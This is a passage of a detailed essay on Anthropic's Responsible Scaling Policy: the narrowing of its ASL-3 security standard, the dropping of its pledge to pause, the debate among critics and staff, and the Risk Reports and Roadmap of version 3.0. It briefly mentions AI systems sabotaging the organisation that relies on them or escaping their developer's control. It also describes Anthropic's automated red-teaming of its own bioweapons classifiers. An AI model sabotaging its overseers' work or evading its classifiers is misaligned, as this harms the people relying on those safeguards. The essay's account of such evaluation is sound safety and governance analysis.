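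Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of attackers who should be unlikely to steal a model's weights. Until May 2025 the list included the company's own employees, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place.

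In 2023, Greenblatt had liked that a written policy makes it harder for a company to lower its standards. He reported the change, which Anthropic had called a "minor revision", the day after the announcement. By his account, Anthropic reasoned that theft accounts for little of the danger from amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job do not depend on theft.

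He doubted that the revision was minor. The exemption applied to employees with access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic had not explained. If it meant anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, he thought it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company whose staff could steal the weights may also be vulnerable to outsiders. The change also made the standard harder to check. Employees can judge security by asking how easily they could steal the weights, but under the new wording they could no longer tell from the answer whether the company was meeting its standard.

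He also disagreed with the reasoning. Thieves might take a model for its commercial value and then spread it to people who would use it for weapons. A model that could replace junior researchers could also speed up a less careful developer that stole it.

His other worry was that Anthropic might have been breaking its rule before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. He asked why Anthropic would lower the standard if its security already met it. He offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or deleted copies of the weights from less secure places until the revision took effect. A late security assessment might have found a problem that the company patched in the meantime. Anthropic might also have decided only after 14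 May that the model needed ASL-3 protections, which would have left barely a week before release. He could not tell which was true, and he thought outsiders should not have to take such things on trust.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the protections before it had a model that required them. That makes it less likely that Opus 4 took the security team by surprise, but it does not show which version of the standard the team was trying to meet.

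Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that people had been confused about what Anthropic was aiming for. Some believed that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Others believed the goal did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that goal even without its new limits on outgoing data. He does not discuss the footnote, but the text before 14 May exempted only insiders compromised by a state, so the first group seems to have read it correctly. On his account, Anthropic replaced a standard it could not realistically meet in time with one it probably could. That is hard to reconcile with calling the change "minor", although it does not prove that the company was in breach on any particular day.

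A reader defended late changes in principle, arguing that when nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company learns most as the decisive moment approaches and may reasonably conclude that a lower standard will do. Greenblatt answered that much of the value of publishing a policy comes from letting people object before it applies, and that a change made eight days ahead leaves no time for that. He thought such changes were sometimes acceptable, but that people should regard them as somewhat bad unless the company gives a satisfactory explanation. The reader was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested a short public comment period before any revision takes effect.

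Greenblatt did not think the danger from Opus 4 was existential, and he praised Anthropic for publishing each change. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections and had much weaker ones. Anthropic treated its security standard as an internal rule, which is consistent with the policy's provisions for revision. A commitment would have required it to meet the old standard or hold back the model.

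### Hubinger's replies and Habryka's reading

The removal of the pledge in February 2026 reopened an argument from 2023. A critic on LessWrong had complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. Hubinger replied that it was hard to take the critic seriously, since the critic evidently had not read the policy. He called the conditions "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence about pausing. He added that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause, and that Anthropic had committed to develop further conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3.

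Habryka quoted this exchange in the discussion under Karnofsky's post as evidence that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as binding. He said such dismissals had been routine. In his view Hubinger had been wrong in 2023 as well, because a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. If they did not, they would change the policy. He compared it to a website that assures a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy under a clause that allows this and shares the messages the following week.

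Hubinger answered that Habryka had misapplied the quotation. The critic had claimed that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, but it did. Nobody in that exchange had asked whether Anthropic might later change the conditions. Hubinger also said that people should now put less weight on the original case for RSPs, which had depended on regulation.

He is right that Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what would trigger a pause at ASL-3, and the critic was wrong to deny this, although the conditions for ASL-4 did not yet exist. But as Habryka pointed out, the critic was asking when Anthropic would *actually* pause. If someone asks what a company will do and is told that the answer is in the policy and that only a lazy reader could have missed it, they will reasonably conclude that the policy determines what the company will do.

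Hubinger seems to have believed this himself. He had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause, and he would have had little reason to expect that if he had regarded them as mere statements of intent. He and Habryka set up a public prediction market on the question, with no exception for a change of policy. By April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

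### What employees said in private

Habryka's broader evidence is his memory. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He had been pressing them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art in AI, and many denied that the company had broken any such promise. They said the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that he should hold them to.

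Habryka reports that at other events, employees told him Anthropic was aiming for security that would withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not get there. He thought this was unachievable and predicted that the company would weaken the requirement before having to meet it. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved that level of security into its recommendations for the whole industry. He says no employee ever told him that the policy applied only if competitors adopted something similar, and that the most they said was that the company would revise it as it learned what worked.

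Apart from Hubinger, he names nobody, and no record of the private conversations is public. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, said there was probably some truth in claims like these but that he could not recall encountering such promises firsthand. He was surprised that people had offered so few specifics about who promised what, and who had made important plans based on those promises. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint and said Karnofsky's statements about the policy had been consistent for years.

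Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, asked Anthropic staff when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told all its employees. He wrote that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when it is hard to keep. He also claimed that staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought the policy had plausibly helped attract investors too, though this was unconfirmed.

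In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, rejected the idea that there had been a moment of decision. He said that no version of the policy, including any secret internal one, had defined what a commitment was or what would follow from breaking one. The early versions, he wrote, contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". But he conceded that much of the 2023 text, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, and counted himself among those responsible.

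Thomas accepted some of the specific claims, at least in part, and disputed others. He thought the policy had "definitely" played some role in recruitment, though the talk of not pushing the frontier had played a bigger one, and he regretted whatever part he had in it. He expected that employees had used the policy to brush off critics, but considered the Hubinger quotation a bad example. He disputed that the policy had worked against regulation, arguing that voluntary commitments were meant to show that such rules could work. He declined to discuss fundraising.

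Karnofsky did not address whether Anthropic should have told the public sooner that it might drop its pledge. Staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, in documents widely available within the company, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change was still a proposal at that point, and according to Mowshowitz the board approved it only shortly before its release. Still, anyone judging in mid-2025 how firm the pledge was would have wanted to know that an employee whose main job was the policy was trying to remove the pledge.

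### The charge of a broken promise and the replies

The LessWrong writer aysja made the fullest argument that Anthropic had broken a promise. Aysja wrote that people expected the company to adjust the policy's safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which many had understood to be the whole point and which employees had defended as such. Some people had relied on that structure in choosing their careers.

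There were three main replies.

Karnofsky first replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the documents show that he was right. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its framework would evolve, set out a formal process for changing it, and did not exempt the pledge from that process. It told readers to expect updates that would define the higher safety levels and make "course corrections" to the existing ones. It warned that its early thoughts on ASL-4 would probably bear little resemblance to the final version, but it hoped that the broad framework of levels would last until AI was extremely powerful. Deleting the pledge was neither kind of update, so although Anthropic had the right to do it, it had not warned people that it might make such a change.

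A policy its author can revise can also be a commitment if revising it is difficult. When readers asked Karnofsky what the point was of a commitment that the company could revise at any time, he answered that "anytime" was inaccurate, because this revision had taken a year of hard work. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader, objected that Karnofsky had shown the commitments were inconvenient to revise while arguing that they should be more convenient to revise. A year's delay gives outsiders some protection if they hear about the proposal at the start of the year, but in this case most heard about it at the end.

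The second reply was that a first attempt at a new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal. Karnofsky had always thought of it as a "v1", since other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version had he known that people would treat loosening it as dishonourable. One reader objected that a company going back on its safety promises is different from a project departing from its original vision. The documents do not establish what the policy's authors privately expected. Karnofsky was not yet at Anthropic when they wrote the first version, so his expectations are good evidence of METR's thinking, in which he took part, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed they were signing.

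The third reply was that admitting the change is better than breaking the policy silently, and even the critics mostly accept this. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, and thought officially dropping a commitment showed more integrity than quietly ignoring it later. Williams and Freund considered the open change Anthropic's best available option, ahead of keeping the pledge and then using the escape clause. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He thought it would be strange for the company to pause merely because the old text required it. He also thought people who break promises should be held accountable, and saw no conflict between the two views.

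Anthropic's admission was also incomplete. Karnofsky called the move away from unilateral pausing the biggest change in the new policy and said the company was responsible for the impression that the old one was binding. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think it was "making any kind of U-turn". Kaplan's statement conflicts with the documents on the narrow question of the pledge, since Anthropic wrote that it committed to pause and now makes no such promise.

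The remaining disagreement is about how outsiders should respond when a company loosens a promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against it merely because it loosens an earlier commitment. He fears that such a presumption makes companies afraid to admit mistakes or to promise anything at all. Mowshowitz replies that the commitment depended on that presumption. No court would have enforced the pledge, so only the prospect of people's anger deterred the company from dropping it. If everyone followed Karnofsky's advice, every policy would become a statement of intent, with no more force than the company's current opinion about what is best.

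Karnofsky could accept that, because he says none of his three main goals for RSPs needed ironclad commitments. Those goals were to speed up safeguards, to try out practices that might become law, and to build agreement about the risks. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought that if a company ever did pause, it would be because it would have wanted to anyway. Another participant objected that commitments are meant to influence what others do beforehand. A country promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack to prevent the attack, even though retaliating afterwards might help nobody. On this view, a credible pledge to pause might have changed how competitors behaved before any pause was due. The participant was unsure that it would have, and no one can now find out, because competitors had reason to doubt the pledge throughout.

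There is little documentation of whether anyone was harmed by relying on the pledge. Besides aysja's remark about careers, there is Habryka's account of conversations in which people argued for racing against China. When he said that China would steal the finished model, they told him that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be feasible. He believes some people would have chosen different strategies had they known otherwise. But a participant who had discussed the same level of security with funders and policy researchers had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Thomas's admission about recruitment is the firmest evidence, because it came from the side with a reason to deny it.

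### What remains of the word

The argument over vocabulary continued after the new policy came out. Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting the risks of sufficiently capable models that it used only internally. Habryka asked him not to start using that word again so soon, and suggested "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise. Mowshowitz sided with Habryka.

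Version 3.0 contains promises worded as commitments. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, to publish Risk Reports, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It can revise any of these promises by the same procedure it used to remove the pledge to pause.

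These promises also lack the consequence that the 2023 policy set for falling short. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it still calls unilateral. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, a freedom it would have had without any policy.

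## Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic's leaders dropped the pledge not only because it was inconvenient but also because they had come to think that pausing while competitors carry on may leave the world in more danger than continuing. If they are right, the pledge was a mistake from the start; otherwise, the public lost some protection when they dropped it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the official argument against pausing alone, which Karnofsky and Kaplan expanded on in public. They argue that one company's restraint does little to reduce the danger, which depends on what every leading developer does, and that pausing would give the lead to less careful rivals. In their view, governments would not follow the company's example, because nobody could yet show them convincing evidence of danger. The pause might also last for years, since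 the security that the old policy demanded cannot be achieved in the time available. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen", but it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

### What one company's pause would change

The old policy was meant to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever anyone else did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the four risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls by about a quarter, to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. But if the other three respond by taking more risk, the total is back at 3.9% once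 each of them reaches about 1.33%.

| Illustrative case | Developers still scaling | Risk from each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| One stops, the others carry on as before | 3 | 1% | 3.0% |
| One stops, the others take slightly more risk | 3 | 1.33% | 3.9% |
| One stops, the others race | 3 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| One stops, and governments rein in the others | 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

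Nobody has measured any of these risks, so the example shows only which assumptions matter. Kaplan relied on one of them when he objected, in remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz reproduces, to stopping when others are going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". In the example, the fourth company adds nearly a full percentage point. Kaplan's condition holds only where the companies' risks overlap almost completely. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can try a competitor's model. It is much less plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, because each company trains its own models and each new one adds another chance of escape.

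By the same arithmetic, a pause by the most careful company would also reduce risk the least. If that company had a risk of only 0.5%, its pause would cut the total from about 3.5% to 3.0%, and the gain would disappear if each rival's risk rose to about 1.17%. The developer with the worst safeguards would do the most good by stopping, but it is probably the least likely to do so.

### What rivals would do with the lead

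Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declined to name, would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects a pause by Anthropic would spur them on and probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He also rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them be careful and each rushes only because it fears the others. In that situation, a company can improve matters by showing that it will cooperate, but showing restraint achieves nothing if some rivals simply want to win.

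Karnofsky thinks rivals would not match a company's good behaviour, so promises that depend on their conduct would do little and only governments can slow everyone down. This fits poorly with the policy he led, in which Anthropic blames "a collective action problem". On that diagnosis, rivals would match good behaviour, so companies could make promises that depend on one another's conduct, possibly including a conditional pledge to pause. The policy still contains some promises about competitors, but Karnofsky does not expect much from them. He describes them as a way to signal intentions, with little upside or downside.

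A reader of his post objected that companies don't stay cautious permanently, and saw no reason to keep calling a developer cautious if it keeps pace with an incautious one by also moving as fast as it can. This goes a little too far, because a company can race and still protect its models better than its competitors do. But the value of having a careful company in the lead depends on the company using that lead carefully. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic pushes its competitors to go faster. If a pause eased that pressure enough to lower each rival's risk from 1% to 0.9%, the total in the example would fall to about 2.7% instead of rising.

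Some people outside the company accept the case for racing. Mowshowitz quotes davidad, an AI safety researcher, who thought voluntary slowdowns were a good idea in 2024, when they might have led towards an international agreement. He no longer thinks they could plausibly do so, and he considers racing the right move in 2026 even for someone who cares only about a good outcome for most people now alive. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, endorsed the point about voluntary slowdowns and admitted that the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by now.

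No leading developer has ever paused for long, so there is no good evidence about how rivals would respond. Their response probably depends on how close they are, since a competitor three months behind can take the lead quickly and one two years behind cannot. Karnofsky himself thinks it possible that a few developers far ahead of everyone else could slow AI development somewhat.

### Whether governments would take notice

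The strongest reason for one company to pause alone is that others might follow. Williams and Freund write that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. The signal would be credible because the company would have to give up revenue to send it. If a company publishes a worrying report but keeps selling the model, officials can reasonably wonder how worried it is.

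Karnofsky accepts that this could be true in some circumstances, but doubts that it holds for a company that stops in the grey zone, before it can convince others of the danger. He also argues that the leading company can most credibly offer a truce, so one that has fallen behind may have less influence when it asks for a slowdown that binds everyone.

The table helps show what this disagreement is about. Suppose the total risk is 3.9% without the pause, 4.4% if nobody heeds the alarm and rivals keep racing, and 1.5% if the alarm leads governments to restrain them. The pause then reduces the expected risk only if the alarm has more than about a one-in-six chance of succeeding. Two people who agreed on every other number could still disagree about pausing if one put that chance at a third and the other at a fiftieth. The halts that some companies made in 2026 provide little evidence about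 that chance, since they mostly followed incidents at those companies.

Critics replied that the chance depends partly on what the companies tell people. McInnis wanted Amodei to withdraw his earlier dismissals of a pause and say that one is possible and desirable. McInnis also thought that if commercial incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon things humanity needs to survive, the company should be shouting about it. Mowshowitz argued that a company that changes its plans because nobody wants regulation should have been calling for regulation all along, and he had not seen Anthropic's leaders do that over the years. Williams and Freund, who are friendlier, also think that Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own argument implies.

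A defender of the company answered that Anthropic obviously did not want to leave AI to the companies, and that the new policy was an attempt to create outside checks. Another reader thought this was far from obvious, because Anthropic's comments on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024, and a recent essay by Amodei had seemed cagey.

Habryka and Karnofsky also interpreted the political record differently. Karnofsky had seen almost no appetite for laws limiting the size of training runs, which he thought counted against the campaign for an immediate pause more than against conditional policies like RSPs. Habryka thought governments had shown even less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones, and that political support for slowing down was at or slightly above the low level he had expected in 2023.

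The critics' point has gained some support since then. In July 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework, which it counted as meeting its goal of writing a roadmap for policymakers. The framework focuses on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems. In October the company wrote that governments might also need to target the pace of development directly, because automated research could outrun both safety work and regulation. It promised to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to. This promise suggests that Anthropic believes it can influence political will.

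### How long a pause would last

Karnofsky claims that the old security requirements could have meant a pause of years, and he cites a report by the research institute RAND as support. RAND ranks the security of model weights on a scale that goes up to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make theft a priority. It judged that SL5 "is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

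But Anthropic recommends a lower level for the industry, roughly SL4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old ASL-4 security standard. RAND's verdict was on SL5, so it leaves open whether a company could reach SL4 during a pause of a year or two. There is a little evidence that some of the work is more feasible than Anthropic first thought. Despite its doubts in May about isolated networks, by October the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the effort went into measuring how much these practices would reduce productivity, and the company had not concentrated on the physical security they would also require.

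METR and Anthropic designed conditional pauses for cases where safeguards arrive late, so Karnofsky's point about timing, even if correct, is not by itself an argument against pausing. But a delay makes the pause longer and more expensive, so its outcome depends more on what rivals and governments do in the meantime.

Preventing models from acting against people's interests is harder to schedule. Karnofsky says there is a real chance that researchers will come to understand this danger well, perhaps with help from AI, and a real chance that they will have only an educated guess. Some of the problems may not appear until systems are very advanced. He concludes that a company cannot be confident enough to bind itself in advance. In 2023, Soares had concluded from the same uncertainty that nobody should be building such systems.

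### Stopping for a different reason

Habryka still thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and put its effort into advocating a pause for everyone, but he did not want it to pause merely because its old policy required it. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that stopping for that reason would make it look as if the company had "accidentally promised some dumb things" that took it out of the race and now wanted to hold others back.

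Habryka wants a pause to be a political act with its reason stated openly, not something triggered by a clause in a document. A pause that governments could dismiss as a paperwork mistake would waste the signal. He did not think a short pause at any time in the previous few years would have done much good on its own, but he would have supported one, mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. He would have chosen to halt progress at roughly the level of ability he expects AI to reach in early 2027.

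Karnofsky and Habryka agree that a company should decide whether to pause on the merits at the time, but Habryka believes the time to pause has come. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in various plausible future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He won't commit to one because he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well in advance. They depend on things like the political situation and who would find the evidence persuasive. Outsiders cannot check his judgement against his criteria while the document stays private.

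Another case for pausing does not depend on what anyone else does. Mowshowitz credits Thomas with pointing out that there is a reasonably strong case, based on good character, against imposing a material risk of extinction on the planet. People do not usually accept "others would do it anyway" as a reason to take part in something dangerous. Anyone who accepts this argument does not need to calculate the consequences of a pause, but would still have to decide how small a risk is acceptable. Karnofsky allows that a pause could be right on grounds other than its consequences, but he does not say how much weight he gives those grounds.

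### What replaced the pledge

In place of a single promise to stop, Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself at each threshold alongside what it thinks every developer should have to show. The February 2026 version had four thresholds:

| Ability | What Anthropic will do regardless of others | What every developer should have a strong argument for |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
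| Helping expert teams to make weapons far worse than any past catastrophe | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with SL4 security |
| Sabotaging the work of the organisation that relies on the AI | Describe the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
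| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Complete projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and publish Risk Reports with outside review | No user, state, employee or AI system becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendations for the lower weapons threshold and for sabotage, but does not say this about the other two. In his second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz infers that the company does not expect to meet those. He also points out that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is not safe enough by its own account.

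He thinks the safeguards for automated research miss the main danger. They protect against thieves, malicious employees and badly trained models, but he worries most about a sudden leap in ability as AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic's October statement that the speed of progress could itself become an important risk partly matches his view.

The recommendations depend on what counts as a "strong argument", and Mowshowitz asks who decides. For now, Anthropic judges its own arguments, and nobody outside the company can reject a weak one. Mowshowitz would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs, but he also sees the danger in giving a government an arbitrary veto over new models. Anthropic says independent bodies or regulators should eventually decide. Karnofsky compares the arrangement to the American system for approving medicines, in which a company has flexibility in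 making its case but has to address certain topics.

### Risk Reports

A Risk Report must describe the threats Anthropic considers, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every public model and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve every report. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it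 too.

This procedure replaces the old escape clause and adds an outside check, the trust's approval. But none of these steps has to happen before a release, and Mowshowitz considers the lack of any gate before deployment the most important omission. At first he also thought that reports every three to six months would be too slow for a company that released new models about every two months. He dropped most of this objection when he understood that Anthropic must publish an update whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

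Karnofsky expects reports to be more honest when they don't require a company to stop anything. He does not think the policy's wording will force any company to write a good report, or that it needs to. He hopes outsiders will compare the actual reports and shame the worst companies into improving, with the pressure depending on how worried people are about AI.

### The Roadmap

Karnofsky thinks the best goals for a company are ambitious but achievable, just as he would run a five-kilometre race faster trying to beat his personal record than the world record. By this reasoning, the goals for ASL-4 were too far out of reach to give staff anything useful to aim at. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to be enough to make people meet the new goals. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspiration will look bad enough to provide the incentive that a possible halt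 did.

The Roadmap's record so far partly supports each of them. Anthropic met one hard, specific goal early by building an automated system to get around its own biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier that the company tried, and tied on the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months.

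Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It kept its published description of how Claude should behave up to date and used tools for looking inside models in its assessments, but it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. In October it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would work better. The five remaining goals with dates included two on policy and one each on general security, investigating attacks automatically, and monitoring all important AI development inside the company. None was specifically about alignment, which Karnofsky says nobody can schedule.

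All five goals had target dates later than 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. The company had written that it expected to finish most of its Roadmap goals by the time its systems reached that threshold, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027. Because it based the declaration on future models, it may still finish some of the goals in time. It has to discuss any missed goals in a Risk Report.

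### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in a narrow range of cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

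Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic has promised nothing about delay in the most likely case, where a strong competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, and Karnofsky says that such things are very hard to know. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic continues. Soares criticised the same default in the 2023 policy, although the uncertainty then was about Anthropic's own models.

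Mowshowitz also worries that the company will lose the practical ability to pause. He finds no equivalent in the new policy of the old duty to be able to afford a pause. A company that has signed contracts on the assumption that it will not pause may be unable to, even if its policy allows it.

### The duty of outside review

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when it heavily redacts a report on a model past the AI research threshold. It may withhold information from the reviewer only when the law requires it or when necessary to protect its legal rights. The reviewer must assess the report's reasoning, the level of risk and the fairness of the redactions, and may publish criticisms of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

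Karnofsky explains the narrow trigger for outside reviews by calling them "high-stakes and experimental". A reviewer the company has chosen has great credibility, and the company can hardly argue back in public about secret details. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees are friends with people in AI safety nonprofits and may become major donors to them. He thinks the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower and says it ended up where it did partly for lack of time. Mowshowitz replies that reviews that do not stop a release carry little risk for the company, so it could simply start doing them.

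Anthropic obtained two reviews from METR, though neither Karnofsky's promise nor the policy obliged it to. The reviews cover one of the four threats that each report has to assess. In April, Anthropic let the trust ask for a review, so the company's executives are no longer the only people who can start one early. Whether the trust has used this power is not public.

### The view from GovAI

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to accept it. Their analysis is useful because they agree with Anthropic's main premise, that one company cannot solve the problem, and still find much wrong with the policy.

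They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They worry more that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker promises without the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without needing anyone else's cooperation. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. It is hard to use the collective action argument against these suggestions, since Anthropic could adopt either one without falling behind its competitors.

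They point out in the policy's favour that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They value the reports on internal models, because such models can be dangerous before release, and say that no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in a structured way. The Roadmap also gives outsiders something concrete, unlike the old ASL-4 standard.

Williams and Freund base their judgement on a comparison of three options: keep the pledge and really pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They reject pausing because Anthropic would fall behind and, in the company's view, lose its ability to do safety research. They do not test the company's claim about safety research. Their comparison also leaves out Habryka's proposal to drop the pledge and stop anyway, as a deliberate political act. A reader who thinks a pause might prompt governments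 to act can accept everything they say about honesty and still reject Anthropic's choice.

### What the law already requires

Karnofsky thinks that governments have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances. If so, a company that pauses cannot expect a law to hold back its rivals. A reader challenged him on this, citing three laws.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Williams and Freund note that the safety chapter of a Code of Practice spells out the Act's general requirements for the most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to go on developing, selling or using a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is a conditional pause on development as well as release. However, each company decides what is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused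 to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

The code may bind Anthropic more tightly than its own policy does. It covers the risks "stemming from the model", which seems to rule out the excuse that competitors impose the same risk. Version 3.0 of the policy lets Anthropic go ahead with a model that it considers dangerous in absolute terms if it explains its reasoning and gets the right approvals. No one has yet tested whether European regulators would accept the same reasoning.

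A reader who described California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in the same terms asked Karnofsky how these laws differ from the kind of regulation that would have kept Anthropic from dropping its commitments. SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, but the framework does not have to contain a rule for stopping, and a company may amend it if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and it did not prevent the removal. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

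So Karnofsky is right about the two American laws and too sweeping about Europe, which has a rule for stopping but lets the company set the standard. He is right about specific safeguards in all three cases, since none of the rules specifies a level of security that a company must reach.

The laws do overlap with the Risk Reports, the part of version 3.0 that its supporters like best. Williams and Freund think companies must already give broadly the same information to the authorities in California and Europe, so Anthropic's main addition is to publish it. That fits Karnofsky's observation that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz uses the observation against him, arguing that if lawmakers copy what companies have promised, they have one less promise to copy now that Anthropic, which invented the promise to pause, has withdrawn it.

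## Whether any company has paused because of its policy

For almost three years people argued about conditional pauses without a clear example of one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work on safety grounds. These halts are evidence for responsible scaling policies only if the policies caused them. In the kind of clear case Christiano had in mind in 2023, a model reaches a danger threshold the company has already written down, the required safeguards are missing, and the company stops until they are ready, despite a real loss to itself.

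A policy can also work without a pause if the prospect of one makes the company finish its safeguards early. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without announcing a pause, but this is a weak example because it had narrowed the security standard eight days before.

### The bet on Anthropic

In October 2023 Hubinger wrote that there was "a reasonable chance" that Anthropic's security commitments would lead it to pause scaling. Habryka objected that the company could simply work through its security checklist. Hubinger replied that the measures had to come before an ASL-3 model, so the company would have to wait if the model came first. He added that he did not know whether Anthropic would announce a pause if it made one internally.

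Habryka then opened a prediction market on whether those commitments would make the company stop scaling for a month or more. He and Hubinger decide the answer together, and if they disagree, Habryka will ask others from a list that includes Soares, Karnofsky and Christiano to settle it. One participant thought a month was too easy a test, since Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make a token effort and resume. They put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5%. When another participant asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments, Habryka said he would resolve the market as "no" unless their replacements were roughly stronger across the board, because otherwise the old ones had not really mattered.

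The market's estimated chance of a pause was 21% in a copy from February 2025 and 11% that October, and it fell to about zero after version 3.0 came out. Few people traded in it, and they used play money, so the exact figures mean little.

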